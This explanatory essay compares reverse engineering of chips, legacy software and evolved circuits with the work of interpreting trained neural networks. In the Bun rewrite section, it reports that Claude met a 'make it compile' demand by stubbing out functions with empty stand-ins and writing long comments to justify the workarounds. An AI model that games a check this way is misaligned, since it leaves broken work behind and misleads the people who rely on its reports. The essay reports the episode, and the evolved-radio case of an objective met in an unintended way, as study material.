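They knew the key had 48 bits, so they looked for a register at least that long near a number of XOR gates, and found it in a corner of the chip. The cipher took up the equivalent of only about 400 simple gates. They made mistakes when tracing its wires by hand, and found them by rechecking their work and testing for statistical properties that a cipher should have, such as producing 0s and 1s equally often in certain blocks.

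The researchers had not traced the control logic, so they still had to learn how data entered the cipher. They guessed that the key and the card's identity number went into the register one after the other. If so, certain changes to the key should cancel out certain changes to the number. They tried many such pairs on a real card and reader, and some passed the authentication check. The pattern of successes revealed the order of the inputs and the structure of the register, and that structure matched the photographs. The match is strong evidence that the structure is right, because a mistake in tracing a wire would be unlikely to show up again in the card's replies.

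### How analysts spend their time

Experts in this work are scarce, and most are employed by governments and specialised companies. For *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2020), Becker, Wiesen and colleagues therefore trained students for 14 weeks and observed eight of the best. The students had to remove a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership, from a netlist of 4,653 components, of which 54 were relevant.

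The students took 254 minutes on average. They spent 12 per cent of the time finding candidate components, 58 per cent checking which ones belonged to the watermark, and 30 per cent removing it. They alternated between inspecting components by eye and writing short programs, and did almost half their inspections in the brief first phase. One expert solved the task in 162 minutes, close to the fastest student's 169, and went through the same phases.

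Nine people are too few to establish how professionals work in general. The task was also favourable, because the netlist had no errors, the goal was clear, and the students had a paper describing the watermarking method. Even so, they spent most of their effort testing guesses. Someone working on an unfamiliar circuit without knowing what was in it would find it harder to form those guesses.

### Automated recovery in 2026

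Karadağ and colleagues concluded that fully automatic recovery remained "elusive". Almost all the methods they reviewed assume an error-free netlist, which analysts rarely get from photographs, and analysts still had to interpret the recovered algorithm by hand. Only 31 of the 187 papers offered public data or software, and the team could reproduce the key results of only seven.

Language models have since automated more of the analysis. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, gave models netlists without any names and asked for a compact description in the kind of code that chip designers write. A separate program tried to prove that each description behaved exactly like the original. A proof is not enough, though, since a gate-by-gate copy would pass. They therefore also measured compression:

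R = 1 − (logical operators in the description ÷ logical operators in the netlist)

A copy scores 0, and "counter + 1" scores well because it replaces a whole chain of gates. A design counted as recovered if it passed the proof and R was above 60 per cent.

Models that received the whole netlist recovered the design in 6 of 21 combinations of model and design. The new method, which cuts the netlist at its registers, succeeded in 17. In a chip with a clock, registers change only at each tick, to values that the gates compute between ticks. Each model received a group of related registers with all the gates that compute their next values, so each piece did a complete job. When Efe and colleagues instead cut two of the netlists by density of connections, which did not keep these jobs whole, none of 12 runs succeeded, although the model had a proof-checker there too.

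Some of the apparent understanding was probably memorisation. One model recovered a publicly available circuit from its whole netlist in four of five attempts. After the researchers changed the circuit's behaviour in four places, the model failed all five times. Their own method recovered the changed version even with a smaller model.

In *RTLREX*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recovered provably equivalent descriptions of all 30 circuits from a 2022 design contest. Automatic analysis failed on one circuit until the language model requested tests around a particular sum. A sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 contributed −512. Signed ten-bit numbers run from −512 to 511 and then wrap around, so the model inferred that the circuit stored the sum as a signed ten-bit number. The corrected description was then proved equivalent to the circuit.

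Both methods remove much of the labour from the later stages, but they start from a clean netlist. The final version of Efe and colleagues' method recovered designs of up to 4,909 gates, and an earlier version recovered one of 20,794. Modern chips can have billions of transistors.

### What stays lost

Even a perfect description of a circuit doesn't explain why it was designed that way. Nohl and colleagues found that the Mifare chip's random number generator returns to the same starting state every time the card powers up, which makes its numbers predictable. The reset needed extra circuitry that served no purpose they could see. The photographs show that the reset exists, but not whether the designers misunderstood the problem, copied an old design or wanted to make testing easier.

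Analysts also can't always tell intended behaviour from accidents. The 6502 responds to some instructions that its manual never mentioned. The simulation reproduces their effects, but only documents or the designers could establish whether anyone intended those effects. The Visual6502 team warns, however, that even a chip's original logic diagrams may differ from what the factory built.

Analysts also do not recover the designer's own description. Tang and colleagues point out that one circuit can have many equivalent descriptions, including a formula and a table of cases. A proof of equivalence shows that a description is correct, but not that the designer thought of the circuit that way.

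### What recovery depends on

Chip analysts succeed because designers follow conventions. One convention is to build a chip from standard cells, which are ready-made gates repeated across the chip, so analysts of the Mifare chip had to identify each type of gate only once. Analysts also recovered the design of the 6502, which was drawn by hand without a cell library, but that chip is small, with 3,510 transistors.

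The Intel 386, released in 1985, has 285,000 transistors. *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor* (2024) recounts that its designers were behind schedule and wrote software to place and wire the standard cells in parts of the chip. No person chose those positions, but Ken Shirriff, who analyses old chips on his blog, could work out the logic because he recognised the cells. Familiar shapes are good evidence of function, but they can mislead. His *Unusual circuits in the Intel 386's standard cell logic* (2025) describes a transistor that did not fit the cell layout and some apparent inverters (gates that turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1) that turned out to be something else.

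Signals in a digital chip are also discrete. Designers leave a wide gap between the voltages for 0 and 1, so an analyst can ignore small variations. The Visual6502 simulation treats every transistor as a perfect, instantaneous switch, and it still runs the games. The clock divides the chip's activity into steps, so analysts can study one step at a time.

Modular layout helps, though less reliably. Designers divide a chip into units with limited connections between them, but design software may merge logic across the boundaries. Karadağ and colleagues note that in real chips the control logic and the data-processing logic often form one large loop, so methods that rely on the two being separate fail.

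Analysts also use textbooks, standards, patents and datasheets to learn what to look for. Without the published DES standard, they would have recognized the 56-bit register only as a row of memories. Feedbagel's *Disassembling the 80386 Microcode* quotes a programmer to whom Shirriff had sent a photograph of the 386's microcode, the 94,720 bits that control its internal steps. The programmer at first did not know how to proceed, because they had only a rough idea of how the chip might work and so nothing definite to search for in the bits.

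Most of these conventions exist because the designers had to understand the chip themselves. A team can't divide the work or find and fix faults unless its members can reason about one part at a time. Bill Mensch, one of the 6502's main designers, drew its layout on a single sheet so that the flow of the logic would match the wiring. He did this for his own benefit, but it also helped the people who studied the chip 35 years later.

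### What a trained network has instead

Some of these supports are better in a trained network than in any chip. Researchers with the network's file need no acid or microscope, and dust can't hide a connection. They can change any weight directly, whereas the Chipworks team had to use an ion beam to change one connection on a chip. A network's layers also compute in a fixed order, which divides the work into steps much as a clock does in a chip.

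A trained network's neurons resemble standard cells, because nearly all of them apply the same simple formula. But recognising a neuron's formula gives little information about its function, because two neurons with the same formula and different weights may respond to entirely different things. A NAND gate is easier to interpret because it does the same job wherever it appears.

A chip's signals are discrete, but a neural network's activations can take many values, and usually no gap separates a meaningful activation from a negligible one. Developers divide the network into layers, but in the common case where every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next, the pattern of connections doesn't show which neurons within a layer belong together. Researchers would have to look for groups in the connection strengths or the activations, and training may not produce any.

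A trained network's documentation describes only how it was trained. That is enough to suggest some hypotheses, but no datasheet lists the parts that training produced. The network may have learned a textbook method or one that nobody has written down. Training can succeed without anyone understanding the result, whereas chip designers had to keep their circuits understandable to get them to work.

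## How do programmers come to understand software whose authors have gone?

Programmers, like chip designers, have to understand what they are building, but with software much of that understanding is later lost. Dozens of people may have patched a bank's payments program since 1985, and most of them have retired without writing down why they made their changes. Programmers call a program legacy software when it is still in use but its authors or documents are largely gone. Its maintainers usually have the source code, which is the text its authors wrote. Sometimes they have only the compiled program, the machine instructions that another program, a compiler, produced from that text.

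### From redocumentation to design recovery

In *Reverse engineering and design recovery*, Chikofsky and Cross (1990) defined the terms that software engineers use for this work. They defined reverse engineering as analysing a system to identify its components and how they relate, then describing the system in another form or more abstractly, without changing it.

The most modest level is redocumentation, which gives a new view of the program without making it more abstract. For example, software can use the source code to draw a chart of which functions (named pieces of a program that each do one job) call which others. In design recovery, the analyst adds knowledge from outside the program, such as how banks charge interest, and works out what the parts are for. A newcomer might learn from redocumentation that a certain function runs on the last day of each month, and from design recovery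 that it charges interest on overdrafts. Chikofsky and Cross also distinguish restructuring, which changes a program's form but not its behaviour, from reengineering, which rebuilds the program in a new form.

In *A Reverse Engineering Methodology for Data Processing Applications*, Kamper and Rugaber (1994) looked for individual design decisions in the source code and linked them to what the system did. A decision can be understood only by comparing it with its alternatives. If a program stores a running total for each account, somebody chose to do that instead of adding up the entries each time. The analyst can see the running total but has to think of the alternative herself, so the design she recovers may not be the one the author intended.

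### What compiling destroys

This short function, in the programming language C, works out what a customer owes in pence. Members get a tenth off large orders.

```c
int amount_due(struct order *o) {
    int total = o->unit_price * o->quantity;
    if (o->is_member && total > MEMBER_MINIMUM) total -= total / 10;  /* agreed with marketing */
    return total;
}
```

A decompiler is a program that tries to turn machine instructions back into source code. From the compiled version of this function, it might produce:

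```c
int FUN_00101149(int *param_1) {
    int iVar1 = param_1[0] * param_1[1];
    if (param_1[2] != 0 && 5000 < iVar1) iVar1 = iVar1 - iVar1 / 10;
    return iVar1;
}
```

The arithmetic and the order of the steps have survived, though the decompiler had to restore the division by 10. Division is slow, so compilers usually replace division by 10 with a multiplication by 1,717,986,919 followed by a division by 2³⁴, which a processor can do quickly by shifting bits. With the remainder dropped, 6,000 still gives 600. Decompilers include rules that recognise this pattern and turn it back into "/ 10".

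The names are gone, and the decompiler has labelled the function with its address in memory. It can't determine whether the three numbers belong to an order or are just a list. MEMBER_MINIMUM has become 5000, with no sign that this means fifty pounds. The comment is gone too, and it was the only clue to why members get a tenth off and not a fifth. A compiler may also copy a function this short into every place that uses it, and then the decompiler can't detect that it was ever a separate function.

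Compiled programs often contain leftover text, such as error messages and file names, and this text is often an analyst's best starting point. In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wanted to check whether Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, was running on a newly rewritten version of a program called Bun. He searched his copy of Claude Code for readable text and found 563 source file names ending in ".rs", the suffix for Rust, the programming language used for the new version.

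### Naur and the programmers' theory

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the real product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documents are secondary. In his view, maintainers who have the complete source code, comments included, still lack the main thing they need.

Naur took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics knows the formula for force and can also see that it applies to both pendulums and planets. Naur held that no set of rules can capture how we see such similarities, just as none can capture how we recognise a face. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds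 to in the world and why it is the way it is. They can also see which existing part a new feature resembles and where it belongs.

His main evidence is a story about a compiler. Group A wrote one that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and received the annotated source code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, Group B proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A saw the problem at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over Group B's compiler without Group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

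Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it goes on running and producing useful results. He called reviving it from documentation alone "strictly impossible", then softened this, saying that revival is costly and may produce a theory different from the original. He advised a new team to throw away the old program text and solve the problem from scratch.

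The compiler story does not quite support the strict claim. By Naur's account, the documents discussed at length the facilities that Group B failed to use. In his other case, a 200,000-line program for monitoring factories, he also traces the customers' difficulties to a poor understanding of documents they already had. Both groups had the information in writing but didn't see when it applied. Naur would reply that seeing when it applies is what having the theory means. But newcomers might still learn this without the authors, given enough time and a program they could experiment on.

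### The concept assignment problem

A few years later, in *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*, Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster described the gap as a task for the newcomer. They argued that people understand a program when they can relate its structures to what they already know about the world. The task, which they called the concept assignment problem, is to find the relevant human concepts and match each to the code that implements it. *Program Understanding and the Concept Assignment Problem*, a later version of the argument, gives the example of a line of code that requests a seat on a flight, checks that it is available and reserves it for a customer. A programmer shows understanding by saying that the line "reserves an airline seat", rather than by reading it aloud, because those words refer to things outside the code, such as passengers and planes.

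Biggerstaff and colleagues argue that solving the problem requires plausible reasoning, in which the analyst makes a reasonable guess and looks for evidence. The decompiled function above takes a tenth off totals over 5000, which suggests a discount. The third number might record a membership card, a voucher or a staff account. To find out, the analyst looks for the code that sets it. If that code runs when a customer pays an annual fee, membership is the best guess. A language model may produce the same guess immediately, because it was trained on many similar functions, but someone still has to check it.

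On this account, programmers can recover a program's meaning piece by piece, with some pieces better supported than others. On Naur's account, the pieces together would not make up the theory, because a theory has no inherent division into parts.

### Outsiders who recovered a program

Outsiders have sometimes recovered a program with no help from its authors. In 2019, fans of Nintendo's 1996 game *Super Mario 64* published source code they had reconstructed from the compiled game. Their code compiles to the original game, byte for byte. It helped that Nintendo had compiled the game with most optimizations switched off, so its machine instructions followed the lost source closely. Other programmers have since used the reconstruction to make the game run on PCs.

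The fans did well on two of Naur's three tests. They can say what most parts of the code correspond to in the game, and they can change it sensibly. They are less able to justify it. If a constant sets how high Mario jumps, they can show what happens when it changes, but not whether a designer chose it carefully or left in the first value that felt right. An exact match doesn't show what the designer was thinking, as with a recovered circuit, and the fans made up most of the names in their version.

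Naur's strict claim is only about revival from documentation alone, whereas these fans could also run the game as often as they liked and had known its world for twenty years. The case is therefore consistent with his claim, but it undermines the more pessimistic conclusion that a program is lost once its authors have gone. It also fits well with his warning that the revived theory may differ from the original.

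### How maintainers work

Few maintainers try to understand a whole program. Experienced programmers usually look for only what they need to know for the task at hand. If customers complain about discounts, a maintainer first has to find the code that handles discounts. One way is tracing, which means recording which functions run and with what values. She traces an order with a discount and one without, and any function that appears only in the first trace is a good candidate.

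Before she changes that function, she needs to know what it does now. In *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004), Michael Feathers recommended what he called characterization tests, which record a program's actual behaviour, right or wrong. The programmer writes a test that calls the function and expects an answer she knows to be false. The test fails and reports the real answer, which she then copies into the test as the expected one. For the discount function, she might end up with these:

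| Unit price | Quantity | Member? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6000 | 1 | yes | 5400 |
| 5000 | 1 | yes | 5000 |
| 5009 | 1 | yes | 4509 |
| 6000 | −1 | yes | −6000 |

An order of exactly £50 gets no discount, and the 10% discount is rounded down in the shop's favour. The last row looks like a mistake. If the shop enters a return as a quantity of −1, a member who paid £54 gets £60 back. But another part of the system may correct the refund, or the accounts department may have been correcting it by hand since 1998. The maintainer keeps the test as it is until she finds out. The test will fail if she changes the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether anyone wanted that behaviour.

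Her caution is reasonable because many of the constraints on an old program are not in its files. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (2026), Addy Osmani writes that the code of such systems no longer fully describes how they behave, since other teams have come to depend on undocumented behavior. Maintainers therefore make one small change at a time and rerun the tests after each.

AI tools now automate parts of this routine. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that extracts a program's behaviour as testable rules, each with a reference to the source code, and writes a modern version. It then runs both versions on the same inputs and plants defects to check that the tests detect them. Its best verdict is "PROVEN", but the tests cover only the inputs somebody tried, so this is a much weaker result than the proofs of equivalence for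 netlists, which cover every possible input.

People who work from compiled programs proceed in a similar way. Votipka and colleagues, in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2020), interviewed 16 reverse engineers while they demonstrated how they had analysed a recent program. Most of them looked for malicious software or security flaws. They began with an overview, often searching for readable text and calls to familiar system functions. They then scanned the promising parts more closely, which led to specific questions, and ran the program to answer them. Because they were retracing work they had already done, they may have made it look tidier than it was. Still, the hardware students whom Becker and colleagues watched were working on a fresh problem, and they also spent most of their time checking guesses.

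### Half a million lines in eleven days

Maintainers have traditionally avoided rewriting large programs from scratch, because a rewrite is expensive and loses behaviour that everyone had forgotten. In 2026, several companies rewrote such programs anyway, using language models to write most of the code.

The best-documented case is Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this caused crashes and leaks in Bun. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes, and *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Anthropic's model Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so Sumner was reporting on his employer's product,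 but he gives an unusually full account of what went wrong.

He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and tried the method on three files. Then as many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults, seeing only the changes and not the translator's reasoning. The result did not compile at first, and at one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

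Bun already had a large set of automatic tests, written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on the old version and the new. On Linux they made 1,386,826 checks. In an early run, tests failed in 972 files, and two days later 23 files were still failing. Sumner checked that no tests were being skipped, and merged the new version once they all passed on every platform. Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed.

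The rewrite nevertheless introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's Zig code had a necessary step inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from released software, so the step was lost and live updating of web pages broke in some projects. The developers' test builds kept the assertion and worked. In another place, the translation kept a temporary value of 64 where the original had used up to 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some projects exceeded the new limit. The change also exposed an old counting error that Claude had copied from the Zig code.

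### How much understanding the rewrite needed

Nobody had to understand every part of Bun for this to work. Claude translated each file to match the original closely, which required knowing both languages and how the file's data fitted with its neighbours, but not why a function existed. In a slide lecture called *Reverse Engineering*, Tudor Gîrba describes American B-29 bombers that landed in Russia in 1944 and the instruction to copy everything, fast. A faithful copy preserves a design, including its mistakes, even if the copyist can't explain it.

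The tests also recorded a good deal that people had learned earlier. Somebody had written each one because a certain behaviour mattered or had once gone wrong. The rewrite could go wrong unnoticed in cases nobody had thought to test, such as a project with more than 270,272 long file names.

Sumner's knowledge mattered too. When he asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to excuse its workarounds. The workarounds resemble Group B's patches because they met the immediate demand but harmed the design. Sumner noticed them and told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. In Naur's terms, Bun had never died, because its author was in charge of the rewrite.

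GitHub, the code-hosting company, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot programming agent more gradually, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 and a half weeks. Toub, who led the work, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before AI agents. By his estimate, reported in Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), it took about $120,000 for the models and three weeks of his own time. The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the project, so users were running the new parts long before the last was finished. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 sets of changes, with automatic tests and human review. But Jovanović notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) that no human read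 all 800,000 lines.

Engineer's Codex says such jobs suit AI agents because the old program serves as the specification for the new one, but adds that agents tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour. This is a serious limitation for legacy software, where much of the important behaviour is hidden. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of one engineer, one month and a million lines of code. In it, van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI could modernize a system of several million lines in months. Sumner completed his port faster than the advertised rate, which weakens the objection about speed. But van Deursen was thinking of governments and banks, and few of their old systems have both a million automatic checks and the original author available.

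So neither rewrite tests Naur's claim about dead programs. A fair test would be to give AI agents a program whose authors had all gone, ask them to add a feature that cut across its existing structure, and check a few years later whether the structure had survived.

### When there was never a source text

Some of these practices carry over to trained networks. Researchers can trace and compare a network's activations on two inputs, and developers can record its answers before they change it, as in a characterization test. But the tests have to cover a wider range of behavior than they do for ordinary software. A programmer who edits one function can often show that most of the program never uses it. Further training usually changes weights throughout the network, so training meant to improve its arithmetic might also affect its ability in French.

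Nobody compiled a neural network's weights from a source text, so there is none to recover, although people sometimes compare the weights to a compiled program. When a decompiler prints "param_1[2]", a better name once existed and might still be in an old backup, but a neuron never had such a name. Researchers may still be able to write a readable program as a new description of part of a network, and they can test whether the two behave alike.

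The concept assignment problem is also harder for trained networks. Whoever wrote the airline program was thinking about seats, so an analyst who looks for the concept of a seat is looking for something the programmer had in mind. A group of neurons may match a human concept closely or only roughly, or it may respond to a mixture that has no name.

By Naur's definition, a trained network was never alive, because no team ever had a theory of how its parts do their work. His advice to discard a dead program and start again doesn't help. He expected the new team to build a theory as they wrote the replacement, but developers who train a new network from scratch get another set of weights that nobody wrote.

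## What happened when circuits were evolved instead of designed?

In the 1990s, a few researchers used automatic search to produce electronic circuits, much as developers produce trained networks, and then tried to explain the results. Nobody had designed the circuits in detail, but the researchers could probe, damage and copy them freely. Their work is the closest precedent for the study of trained networks.

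### Telling two tones apart without a clock

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, worked with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit a computer can quickly rewrite. The chip has a 64-by-64 grid of cells. Settings in its memory determine which simple logic function each cell applies to the signals from its four neighbours, and which signals it passes on. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of this grid, where 1,800 bits specified the whole circuit (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

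The circuit had to tell apart two tones, of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second, by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. This is easy with a clock to time each wave, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within five billionths of a second, so the hundred cells had to distinguish waves that lasted at least 20,000 times longer than their own delays, which many people thought was impossible.

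The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. The score followed this rule:

score ∝ |k₁A₁ − k₂A₁₀|

A₁ and A₁₀ are the total readings for the low and the high tone. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so it didn't matter which tone gave the high voltage. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. When he had earlier set both to 1, the search got stuck on such circuits.

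The computer then kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones from parents chosen mostly from the high scorers. It often spliced two parents together, and it flipped two or three bits per string on average.

The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant high voltage regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best circuit roughly copied its input. At generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Over the next thousand generations, the circuits produced waveforms that Thompson thought "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and he stopped the search at 5,000. The search took two to three weeks, while he worked on something else.

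### Finding the cells that mattered

Thompson first traced the wires and found that only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, held its output at a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Thompson was left with 32 cells that the circuit needed. Biologists and AI researchers also remove or silence parts to see what changes, and they call this ablation.

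Silencing any one of certain cells in the top left corner did too little harm for the automatic test to detect. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch the occasional spike. Silencing all of these cells together did noticeable damage, so an investigator who relies on silencing one part at a time may dismiss every member of a group that matters.

Some of the 32 cells also had no path to the output. When Thompson silenced one of them, the circuit worked much worse, even though no other cell used that cell's result. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. An analyst working from a netlist would have judged them irrelevant.

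The circuit depended on its surroundings too. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures it had evolved in. When Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb, or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the frequency at which the output switched rose or fell, and the circuit began to make errors. When he loaded the same 1,800 bits into a different part of the same chip, the score fell by about 7 per cent. Another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance there. The bits didn't fully describe the circuit, because its behaviour also depended on the particular piece of silicon.

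### A timer that is still while it times

Thompson and Paul Layzell published a longer analysis in 1999. They drew the circuit as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate and divided the diagram into three parts connected by loops. According to the diagram, whenever the input went high, all the gates would settle within 20 billionths of a second and stay still until the input fell. Yet the output switched only just after the input fell, and its response correctly reflected how long the input had been high, so something was recording the length of the pulse while no gate was active.

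The researchers found it hard to believe that the circuit was inactive during a pulse, so they looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption dropped to its idle level during a pulse. They routed internal signals to the outside one at a time, which sometimes stopped the circuit from working, and saw no changes. They built a detector for very brief signals out of two cells, and it detected none. A computer simulation of the circuit never worked, and neither did a copy made from separate small chips.

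They also went back through the saved generations to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After each pulse it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate, although the two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

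This evidence explained most of the final circuit. After a pulse, one part starts to oscillate in one of two ways, and the other two parts turn the difference into a steady output. This works only if the signals between the parts arrive at the right moments. The unconnected cells lie along the signals' path and slightly change the delays. Thompson and Layzell never established how the length of the pulse determines which oscillation starts. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell mention that the cause may be parasitic capacitance, the small, unplanned storage of charge in a chip's materials.

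The analysis was still useful to an engineer who might want to rely on the circuit. Tests during evolution lasted only seconds, so they could not rule out sudden misbehavior after months of running well. But all the gates return to the same fixed state every time the input goes high, so the circuit has little opportunity to drift into an abnormal state. Thompson and Layzell therefore had some assurance about its long-term behavior without fully understanding the mechanism, but not about how it would respond to external changes such as a drop in temperature.

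### Circuits that used the room

Layzell tried to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regular wave, from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. He wanted them to run at 25,000 cycles a second without a capacitor, the component that normally sets the timing. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, but he could not fully explain the results. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

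Random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell had also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. Some circuits scored well without oscillating. Bird and Layzell concluded that these were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using the board's printed wiring as an aerial. The waves were steady enough to earn a good score during the two milliseconds that each measurement took. Other circuits failed when somebody unplugged the oscilloscope used to observe them, or a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench.

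The evolved radio shows, in part, how an objective can differ from what its designer wants. Layzell wanted an oscillator, but the score measured only the output signal, and he had not thought of every way to produce it. Training a neural network carries the same risk, since it favours anything that lowers the loss, including the use of accidental patterns in the data.

The physical side of the lesson largely does not carry over to trained networks. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated circuit could never have become a radio, because a simulation contains only the interactions that its programmer put in. The same is true of a trained network, whose outputs follow from its weights by arithmetic. A neuron with no path to the output cannot affect it, and neither can changes in the room around the computer. A copy of the network on another computer behaves almost exactly like the original,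 with small differences due to rounding. Thompson and Layzell, by contrast, could not reproduce their circuit in a simulation.

### An antenna that passed its tests

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission launched three small satellites on 22 March 2006, carrying antennas whose shape no engineer had drawn. Linden, Hornby and colleagues chose the general type, a wire antenna, and let a program evolve lists of instructions for building one, such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". A simulator calculated how each antenna would radiate. Each antenna's score combined its signal strength in the required directions with how well it matched the radio equipment.

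While the first evolved antenna was in its flight tests, NASA changed the satellites' orbit, which added a requirement. The team revised the score and the permitted shapes, and within a month had evolved and built a new prototype, a single bent wire. Measurements in an echo-free chamber confirmed that it met the requirements. A contractor had also designed an antenna by conventional methods. In tests with a satellite mock-up, efficiency was 38 per cent with two of the contractor's antennas and 93 per cent with two evolved ones.

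NASA did not need to know what each bend in the wire was for. The requirements stated in numbers everything the antenna had to do, such as the minimum signal strength at every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis. Engineers could measure the signal across that range, and the physics of antennas gave them good reason to trust that it would not vanish between neighbouring measurements. As Mao and Hong argued, nobody can write such a list for a chatbot, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer completely.

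### Hora and Tempus

Thompson was not surprised that his circuit lacked separate modules, because nothing in his method favoured them. However, a well-known argument by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) suggests that evolved things should have them. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, he observed that cells form tissues, tissues form organs, and departments form companies.

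Simon called such systems nearly decomposable because interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. He imagined a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, almost independently of the others, while the whole building takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperatures. Someone studying a nearly decomposable system can therefore examine one part at a time and treat the rest as an average.

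Simon explained why such systems are common with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. If Tempus stops to answer the telephone, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and then joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is assembling.

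Suppose the chance p of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added. On average, finishing an assembly of k parts then takes this many steps, including the repeated ones:

steps = ((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1) ÷ p

For Tempus, k is 1,000 and the answer is about 2.3 million steps. For Hora, k is 10 and the answer is about 10.6 steps. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), so a watch takes him about 1,174 steps. Simon put Hora's advantage at about 4,000 times. Saltzer corrected that figure to 1,973 in *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (1996), using the calculation above.

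Simon did not take his own figure seriously as an estimate for biology, but he thought that complex things arise much faster when they can be built from stable intermediate forms, and that most of the complex things we find in nature were therefore built that way.

### When selection leaves a tangle

The story of Hora and Tempus depends on unfinished work falling apart. In Thompson's experiment, the best work so far was never lost, because the computer copied the best string unchanged into every new generation. A half-trained network saved to disk also survives interruptions to its training. So neither search needs to build stable subassemblies, as Hora did, to keep its progress.

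Simon later gave a version of the argument that does not depend on interruptions. In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (2002), he argued that nearly decomposable organisms improve faster under mutation and natural selection because a change to one part is less likely to spoil the others. But a search may not produce nearly decomposable designs, even if they improve faster.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested how selection affects small simulated neural networks. Each network received an eight-pixel image and had to detect whether the left and right halves both contained a certain kind of pattern. The task divides in two, so a well-organised network would process each half separately and then combine the answers. The researchers selected networks only for correct answers in some runs, and also for shorter connections in others.

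| After 25,000 generations | Correct answers only | Correct answers and short connections |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that kept left and right inputs in separate modules | None | 56 per cent |
| Typical performance | 98 per cent | 100 per cent |

Q compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network of the same size. When Clune and colleagues changed the question from "both sides" to "either side", the networks with short connections typically adapted in 3 generations and the others in 65. Simon was right, in this case, that modular systems adapt faster. But selection for performance alone did not produce modular networks, because the researchers found that both modular and non-modular networks could perform perfectly.

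In similar simulations, described in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), networks did not evolve modules within modules unless selection penalized connections, even when the task had that structure. Repeatedly changing the goal while keeping its subproblems the same can also produce modules, but according to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, this works only at certain rates of change and fails with some types of network.

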